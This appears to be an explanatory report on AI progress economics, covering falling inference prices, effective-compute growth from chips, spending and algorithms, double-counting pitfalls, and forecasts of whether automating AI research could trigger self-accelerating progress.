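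The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time. On average, it drops 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that level but only 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. A buyer who needs last month's best performance can therefore expect much larger savings than one who needs only what was possible two years ago.

List prices have fallen more slowly over the long term. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or about 4-fold a year without adjusting for quality. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had cut or frozen prices within six weeks in mid-2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million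 output tokens, less than Opus 5. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 matches the more expensive Fable 5.1 on many tasks.

### Distillation, other savings or thinner margins?

Steven Byrnes suggests that distillation explains most of the decline in running costs. The timing fits, because developers can start distilling a strong model as soon as it is available. Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons why costs fall faster at higher levels of performance. But none of these price studies measures the effect of distillation.

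Their estimates suggest that distillation is unlikely to explain most of the fall. In mathematics, where costs fell 11.7-fold a year, distillation would have to cut them by more than 3.4-fold a year to account for more than half of the fall on a logarithmic scale. That is slightly more than the 3.3-fold left for all algorithms and data combined. On GPQA Diamond, distillation would have to account for 2.3-fold of the 3.2-fold left for algorithms and data, which is possible but would leave only 1.4-fold for all other improvements in them. The intervals are wide enough that Byrnes could still be right, but distillation seems more likely to be one large cause among several.

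Competition explains part of the rest. Like chip makers, sellers of inference can cut prices by accepting thinner margins, but they can't do so every year. In mathematics, the yearly fall in price for all models was 2.5 times as large as for open models, which suggests that shrinking margins played a big part. On GPQA Diamond, the fall for all models was only 1.15 times as large.

The slowdown that Epoch found also fits this explanation. Hindustan Times' account of the report, *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, notes that the first company to reach a new level of capability can charge extra until others catch up. Epoch didn't test this explanation, and distillation would produce much the same pattern. The two causes may also work together, because a competitor that distils a strong model can force the original developer to cut its price.

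Open models' prices are an imperfect guide to costs, too. A host may charge more because customers trust it, or charge less than its costs to attract them. Still, open models' prices are probably a better guide to lasting efficiency gains than those of the newest proprietary models, which can fall sharply as soon as a competitor appears.

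## What growth rate results when chips, spending and algorithms are combined?

On a fixed budget, better chips and better training methods probably give a developer several times as much effective compute each year. The most widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress implies that effective compute grows by about 350% a year. Other plausible estimates imply growth as low as 94% or as high as 1,400%.

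### Multiplying the growth rates

Growth in effective compute is a product of yearly factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency × growth in the length of training runs

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the first three factors, written g_i, g_h and g_a. A developer that starts with effective compute C₀ has (g_i × g_h × g_a)^t × C₀ after t years. The fourth factor, growth in run length, is needed only if "spending" means the value of the chips, because the same chips do 50% more calculations in 150 days than in 100. If "spending" means the cost of renting the chips, it is already 50% higher for the longer run, and a separate factor would count the extra days twice.

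When the budget and length of a training run stay the same, growth comes only from chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that chips contribute a factor of 1.49. Estimates for algorithms vary widely. Steven Byrnes puts the factor at about 1.3 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues puts it at about 3. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10.

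| Algorithmic gain per year | Combined with chips | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 94% | 12.6 months | 7-fold |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 347% | 5.6 months | 89-fold |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | 1,390% | 3.1 months | 3,300-fold |

The lowest case understates total algorithmic progress because Byrnes leaves out better data. Patel and Han included it in experiments with small models and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, which would raise the combined rate to 2.3-fold. The highest case is a personal judgement, and Ho's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold gives a combined rate of 3-fold to 75-fold. Scher's catch-up estimates for MIRI start even higher, at 16-fold, but they apply only to matching a capability that already exists. The chip estimate matters much less, since varying it across its 90% interval moves the middle case only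 between 4.1-fold and 5.0-fold.

For effective compute to grow by 300% a year on a fixed budget, algorithms must improve 2.7-fold a year, which is the 2024 study's central estimate before rounding. Growth of 200% requires only a twofold improvement. Most studies based on test scores find faster progress than twofold, while small controlled experiments find slower progress. "Several hundred percent" is therefore more likely than not to be right for the abilities that tests measure, but no controlled experiment has shown it.

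### Growth in training compute

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Better chips account for a factor of 1.49 a year, and higher spending and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. If algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, the effective compute of the largest runs grows about 15-fold a year.

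The largest training runs haven't always produced the best models, however. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year, barely more than better chips alone would provide on a constant budget.

Companies also use computing for experiments, and this use has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates from reported projections that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. With chips that do 1.49 times as much per dollar, the 2025 budget would buy about 2.7 times as much computing as the 2024 budget. A forecast of "compute growth" can therefore start from 1.5-fold a year if it follows the best models, 2.7-fold if it follows one company's research, or 5-fold if it follows the largest training runs.

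### Working backwards from capability

The combined growth rate can also be estimated by working backward from gains in capability. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 tests, the most capable models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Capability on this scale rises as k × log(compute), where k is 0.168. With unchanged methods, compute would therefore have to grow by a factor of exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26, each year to produce that gain.

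Ho and colleagues attribute a factor of about 6 to algorithms and data. The remaining factor of 4.5 should be growth in physical compute. Dividing that by 1.49, the factor for chips, leaves about 3 for spending and longer training runs.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Capability units per year | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and data | 5.9 | 0.30 | 54% |
| Chip price-performance | 1.5 | 0.07 | 12% |
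| Spending and longer runs | 3.0 | 0.19 | 34% |
| Total | 26 | 0.55 | 100% |

This breakdown is arithmetic on published figures, and neither Ho and colleagues nor Epoch has made it. It is also fragile, because the algorithmic factor is a residual that includes gains from extra computing at inference and depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a total of 16-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and nearly 100-fold. Physical compute contributes roughly 4-fold in both cases, so almost all of the difference is in the algorithmic factor.

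The implied growth in physical compute also conflicts with Epoch's observation about the best models. If their compute grew at most 1.55-fold a year, algorithms and data would have to supply a gain of about 17-fold a year. The two figures cover different sets of models, and Ho and colleagues could estimate the algorithmic gain only from models with known compute.

The figures also cover different periods. Epoch's chip figure runs to the end of 2025, but many of the models in the capability data were probably trained on chips bought before mid-2024, when price-performance was rising only 6% a year. If chips contributed a factor of only 1.06 a year, spending and longer runs would account for 4.3-fold annual growth instead of 3-fold.

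Ho and colleagues (2024) found that algorithms had mattered less than growth in compute over the previous decade. In the table, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the combined growth. Given these uncertainties, the change may not be real.

### How the product gets too large

Forecasters can easily count the same gain twice, most simply by multiplying growth in training compute, which already includes better chips, by growth in chip performance. For the largest runs, training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, which gives a combined rate of 15× a year. Multiplying again by the 1.49× annual growth in chip performance raises this to about 22×, and after five years the estimate is more than seven times too high.

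Narrower number formats cause a less obvious error. Suppose a new chip costs the same as the old one but does 8-bit operations twice as fast as the old one did 16-bit operations. Engineers find a way to train in 8 bits without making the model worse. The chip maker reports a twofold gain in hardware, and the developer reports a twofold gain in efficiency. Multiplying the two gives a fourfold gain, but the training bill has only halved.

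A forecaster can avoid this problem by using Epoch's chip factor of 1.49. Epoch adjusts for the width of the numbers, so the factor excludes the gain from switching from 16 to 8 bits, and the forecaster can count that gain once, as software. Growth in plain operations per second already includes it as a hardware gain.

Gains can also overlap. When researchers change several parts of a model together, the improvement is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the savings reported in ten papers therefore overestimates the total.

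Some algorithmic gains also grow with compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found for the switch to Transformers. Fogelson and colleagues point out that such progress is mathematically equivalent to faster growth in investment. A developer with a fixed budget would miss some of these gains, so the 4.5-fold case may be too high for that developer even if 3-fold is right for the industry.

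### Amodei's estimate of 4-fold a year

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei guesses that algorithmic progress is now about 4-fold a year, which is close to the middle case. He cites a 2020 paper by his team, apparently Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, that found a rate of 1.68-fold a year, but he thinks progress has probably sped up significantly since then.

Amodei's essay is unclear about whether the 4-fold rate includes better chips. He writes that new hardware shifts the cost curve just as new algorithms do, and that the 1.68 figure excludes hardware and efficiency. This suggests that the 4-fold rate includes them. If so, dividing by 1.49 for chips leaves 2.7 for algorithms, the same as the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. If the 4-fold rate excludes chips, the combined rate is 6-fold.

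Amodei uses the trend to judge DeepSeek-V3, whose low training cost had surprised investors. At 4-fold a year, a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less to train by the end of 2024. Amodei judges V3 to be behind Sonnet by about a factor of two on the cost curve, so it should have cost about eight times less. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, while Amodei says only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost five times less. Amodei concludes that V3 was on trend at best. This is a weak test of the trend, because the factor of two is a guess and Sonnet's exact cost is secret.

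Byrnes also applies his charge that Amodei counts some gains twice to narrower number formats. In his example, a company buys chips that support a narrower format, then adapts its training to use it, which cuts costs 1.3-fold. Someone inside the company might call this algorithmic progress, while an outsider would attribute it to better hardware. If Amodei counts such savings as algorithmic progress, anyone who multiplies Amodei's figure of 4 by growth in chip performance or training compute will count them again.

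That is a good reason to be careful with the number, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. In the essay, Amodei uses it to predict the cost of training a model of a given quality, and doesn't multiply it by anything. Savings from hardware lower that cost just as other savings do.

Byrnes thinks Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, even allowing for slower progress in the past. But the rates in Amodei's essay are consistent with a smaller gain. If the rate was 1.68-fold a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4-fold a year by 2025, the total is about 330-fold. Byrnes's own example, the small model nanochat, shows a 100-fold gain over seven years, excluding hardware savings. A 330-fold gain looks high by comparison, but not absurd.

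### What the growth means for capability

Effective compute is an input, and a model with 350% more of it isn't 350% better. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method of Ho and colleagues to newer data. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage rise in the index is meaningless.

Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. With a k of 0.168, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9 points. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the index therefore rises in a straight line.

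METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead uses a measure that rises exponentially. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Fogelson and colleagues explain the growth with a simple theory. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, it completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is 50% when n is about 0.69/ε. A model with a 1% error rate can therefore complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time, and one with a 0.5% error rate can complete tasks of about 138. Error rates tend to fall as a power of compute, so each doubling of the horizon requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

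The theory explains the shape of the curve better than its speed. Using Chinchilla's scaling law, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate, and so doubling the horizon, takes about 90 times as much compute. Even if effective compute grew 26-fold a year, the horizon would double only every 16 months. But Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58) to real models, and it implies that the horizon doubles with only about three times as much effective compute. When capability rises by 0.55 units a year, that means a doubling about every four months. Models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, and developers train them specifically for such tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

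Progress is currently fast on both measures. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 16 points more than GPT-5 about 13 months earlier. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that METR's time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year.

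These rates have several limits:

- Individual ECI scores are uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval runs from 159 to 165, about five months of progress at the current rate.
- METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit.
- Both measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on both, but not on WeirdML, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

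Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Because the scale is logarithmic, nearly doubling the slope means nearly squaring the yearly growth factor for effective compute, from about 7-fold to about 40-fold. The inputs seem unlikely to have sped up that much. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, and new training methods may have raised the benefit of each extra unit of compute.

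Whether progress feels fast also depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so growth in effective compute helps less and less, and makes little difference once the success rate is near 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and gets a growing benefit from the same growth in compute, because every increase in the horizon is useful.

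### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

If more effective compute comes mainly from larger training runs, a better model should usually have taken more compute to train. GPT-5 is an exception, since OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier, though the exact amounts are secret. Each previous whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend.

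| Model | Release | Training compute | Original capability scale | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 1.60 | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 10 times GPT-4's (pre-training) | 2.09 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5's | 2.65 | 150 |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 fits the compute-based account well. With a k of 0.168, the gain of 0.49 units corresponds to about 19 times as much effective compute, and physical compute increased by a factor of 10. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reaches a similar conclusion by fitting a trend to Meta's Llama 3 models, which were released within eight months of each other and probably used similar methods. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as that trend predicted.

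The next step, to GPT-5, doesn't fit the pattern. Its gain of 0.56 units corresponds to 28 times as much effective compute, but physical compute fell. Even if algorithms improved 10-fold a year, they would supply less than a threefold gain in five months.

Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's success mainly to reasoning techniques in post-training, which it estimates can cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors were already ahead in programming.

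A 10-fold saving explains only part of the 28-fold gain. Some of the rest probably comes from inference, because the capability score is for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, in which the model does more computing before it answers. The growth identity has no term for computing at inference, so this part of the gain shows up as better algorithms.

GPT-5 strongly suggests that a better model doesn't always need a larger training run, but it is much weaker evidence that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. If we count only the final run's compute, we attribute the results of those experiments to algorithms and leave out the compute they used.

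GPT-5 also performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues note that a fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. As with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gap more likely reflects differences between the two companies' methods.

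## Can efficiency keep rising if computing grows more slowly?

Multiplying growth in computing by growth in algorithmic efficiency assumes that neither affects the other. If that is true, a company whose computing stops growing still gets the full algorithmic gain every year. But a shortage of chips, power or money would slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in computing if better methods depend on computing.

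Efficiency gains could depend on growth in computing in two ways. First, researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest. Second, some methods, such as the Transformer, help only in large runs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer may need an expensive experiment to find out which ones work.

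### Methods that pay off only at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025), from the University of Chicago's XLab, sorts improvements into two classes. Compute-independent methods give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent methods give large gains at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute. The researchers used earlier publications to estimate the gains.

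| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 to 50 | Dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7 to 11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | 4.8 to 7 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention (stores less data per token) | 1, but up to 12 times faster at writing text | Dependent |
| Rotary encoding | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | Independent |
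| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster in practice | Independent |

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

The team also tested most of these methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. (Josephson gives the size as 165 million.) They trained each model for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth as many as the full-size version of their program needs.

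| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent methods improved with scale, but neither became better than the baseline. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half, so they don't fit their class very well either. The gain reported for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline there (3.42 against 3.54), so by the paper's definition its gain should be at least 1.

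The experiments left out mixture-of-experts and didn't compare the Transformer with an older design, although these two methods have the largest gains in the first table. The 99% figure therefore relies on the team's reading of the literature, and it covers only pre-training.

### How much computing does a discovery take?

A method that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in just over a day at 40% of its peak speed. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s.

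These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. Discoveries that take little compute may be running out, or researchers may simply be using whatever chips they have. Barnett can't tell which, because the data show how much compute researchers used, not how much they needed.

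Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. If so, progress may still need a growing number of chips for experiments, even if it doesn't need the largest runs.

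### What happens if compute growth halves?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the consequences if research depends entirely on computing. They predict METR's time horizon from two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means improvements become harder to find as methods get better, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. If E grows steadily, the logarithmic growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. The researchers estimate that the horizon grows as (A × C)^0.454. For OpenAI, they use a λ/β of about 0.95.

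Suppose computing for training and for experiments both grow fourfold a year. Algorithms then improve by a factor of 4^0.95, or 3.7, a year. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, computing only doubles each year. The table compares the model's prediction with what would happen if algorithms kept improving at the old rate.

| Case | Yearly growth in computing | Yearly algorithmic gain | Doubling time of the horizon |
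|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4-fold | 3.7-fold | 6.8 months |
| Slowdown, algorithms unaffected | 2-fold | 3.7-fold | 9.1 months |
| Slowdown, algorithms depend on computing | 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 13.6 months |

In the model, halving compute growth also halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's reported spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, the slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

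The result depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to research. When the researchers add human staff as a second input, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes the workforce grows 1.6-fold a year, and a company using AI systems as researchers could expand its workforce much faster. The paper acknowledges that its main model excludes this possibility by assumption.

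In the paper's experiments, the horizon rises with training compute at a similar rate in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This supports the first equation, but it doesn't test the assumption, because it doesn't show what drives A. The historical record doesn't help much either, because computing and staff have both been growing quickly.

More recent data fit the model less well. The model assumes that the horizon grows at a constant rate, doubling about every seven months, but METR now puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. OpenAI's research computing probably grew only about 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, so faster growth in computing doesn't seem to explain the shorter doubling time.

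### Returns to research effort

AI systems that do AI research could raise efficiency faster even on a fixed number of chips. Better methods would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better methods. Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r, defined so that doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The question is whether the next doubling of efficiency takes more or less time than the last one.

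| r | Growth in total effort needed to double efficiency | Growth in the AI workforce | Time for the next doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2 |
| 1 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41-fold | 2-fold | 0.71 |

When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

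*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. It calculates that if r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But for OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of the same quantity (λ/β) that is slightly below 1, at 0.95.

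An estimate of r is only as reliable as the estimate of algorithmic progress behind it. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If research effort triples each year, a 3-fold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency gives an r of 1. Ho's best guess of 10-fold gives 2.1, while the 1.57-fold gain in Patel and Han's small experiments gives 0.4.

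These calculations also overstate the effect of research effort if part of the measured gain came from using the same methods in bigger runs. Ho of Epoch AI thinks this scale-dependence makes a self-accelerating loop less likely than he used to believe, though he doesn't rule it out.

The simple model also treats efficiency as a single number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the number of AI researchers depends on inference compute, not training compute. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model doesn't double the workforce if running the model takes as much compute as before. More capable models help differently, by taking over research tasks that AI couldn't do before.

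Feedback outside AI research could make up for a low r. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research in other sectors and the extra research that economic growth funds. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years. But this feedback loop doesn't work if computing is fixed, because part of its strength comes from buying more computing.

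### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. They multiply three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% increase in research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, because both have grown about threefold a year. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points on Epoch's capability index (ECI). For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

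The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude models made them four times as productive after the models had gained 16 ECI points, a gain in productivity of about 9% per point. They would have needed to become about ten times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

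The threshold is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. Changing that rate alone from threefold to Ho's tenfold lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But in the Rosetta Stone paper, higher estimates of algorithmic progress are paired with a smaller effect of compute on capability. These paired estimates give thresholds between about 11% and 22%, all above 9%. So the conclusion that feedback isn't yet strong enough seems fairly robust, although 9% is an average over more than a year and the latest models may add more.

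An appendix considers what happens if new methods need larger training runs. With training compute T, the usual assumption is that capability = A × T, so better methods always help. The appendix contrasts this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 raises capability to 10,000, but doubling A again adds nothing until T grows. If capability worked this way, automated researchers could invent excellent methods that nobody had enough computing to use.

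A more optimistic explanation for scale-dependence is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to keep scaling up. If computing stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, and such methods may exist.

### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

Doubling a factory's inputs can double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models ignore this limit. These models allow for diminishing returns, but assume that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress at any moment.

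Some calculations in a training run have to happen in order because they depend on earlier ones, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can take three months or more. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one much shorter. AI systems doing research also have to combine their results and avoid repeating one another's work. They can share code and records instantly, so Trammell expects a large but limited one-time improvement over human teams.

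The outcome depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the simple model still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, though later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without raising it indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore does not guarantee acceleration.

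One early test suggests that current AI agents reach a limit quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe how METR had agents try to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.

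### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies reported rapid growth in automated research during 2026. The table combines figures from Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues and Epoch AI.

| Measure | Result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 – May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26%, March – August 2026 | Anthropic |
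| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI | 100-fold rise in six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | Technical workers' own estimates, surveyed by METR |
| Share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code | About 2% to 8%, spring 2025 – spring 2026 | Epoch AI, from the codebase |

Only the Codex figure comes from outsiders who looked at the work itself, and it covers one coding product, not AI research in general. The others are self-reported, and the companies may have commercial reasons to publish impressive numbers.

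None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI is improving. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up only 1.35-fold. Even if AI did 80%, the speedup would be at most fivefold. AI could also speed up the remaining work, but checking its output for mistakes takes time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

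In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) expects that a model could train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though not in 2026. Clark thinks this will probably happen first with a smaller model, because the most advanced ones cost far more and take much human work.

### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct experiment would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. If computing is the bottleneck, doubling the researchers while keeping their chips fixed should produce little extra progress. If labour matters more, doubling the researchers alone should help almost as much as doubling both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra labour to reduce the cost, or asking research managers what results they would expect.

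Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed time. This would show when additional agents start duplicating work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. Keeping the time fixed matters because the easiest improvements run out in a long experiment, and the resulting slowdown could be mistaken for a failure to work in parallel.

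Neither experiment would show whether new methods need larger training runs. To find out, researchers would have to test the same methods at several model sizes, well above the 110 million parameters that Sanderson and colleagues' budget allowed. Companies could also improve estimates of r, without a new experiment, by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

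Ho and Whitfill (2025) make the general case for such tests in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. One reader doubted that the tests were feasible and suggested studying what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. That would help explain why automation is slow or fast, but it wouldn't show how much progress a fully automated team could make with a fixed number of chips.

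## Why do chip plants, power and data centres lag behind demand?

Chip plants take years to build, so their owners have to choose a size long before they know how much computing people will want. A plant that takes three years to build must be big enough for 8 times today's demand if demand doubles every year, or 27 times if it triples. A modest disagreement about the growth rate therefore leads to a 3.4-fold disagreement about how much to build.

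### How lead times magnify forecasting errors

If demand grows by a factor of g each year and the lead time is L years, demand will be g^L times as large when the new capacity opens. Two growth forecasts, g₁ and g₂, therefore imply demand levels that differ by a factor of (g₁/g₂)^L. The table applies this to the midpoints of typical lead times. The lead time for a new chip plant comes from an April earnings call by TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. The others come from a 2025 essay by Epoch AI.

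| Project | Lead time | Demand after 2-fold yearly growth | Demand after 3-fold yearly growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | 6 months | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Building a data centre | 1.5 years | 2.8-fold | 5.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Upgrading a chip plant | 2 years | 4-fold | 9-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Building a large power plant | 2.5 years | 5.7-fold | 16-fold | 2.8-fold |
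| Building a chip plant and raising its output | 4 years | 16-fold | 81-fold | 5.1-fold |

Because newer chips do more, the industry would not need 81 times as many factories. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, spending on chips has to grow only 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year to meet these forecasts. After four years, spending would have grown 3.2-fold under the lower forecast and 16-fold under the higher one, which is still a 5.1-fold gap.

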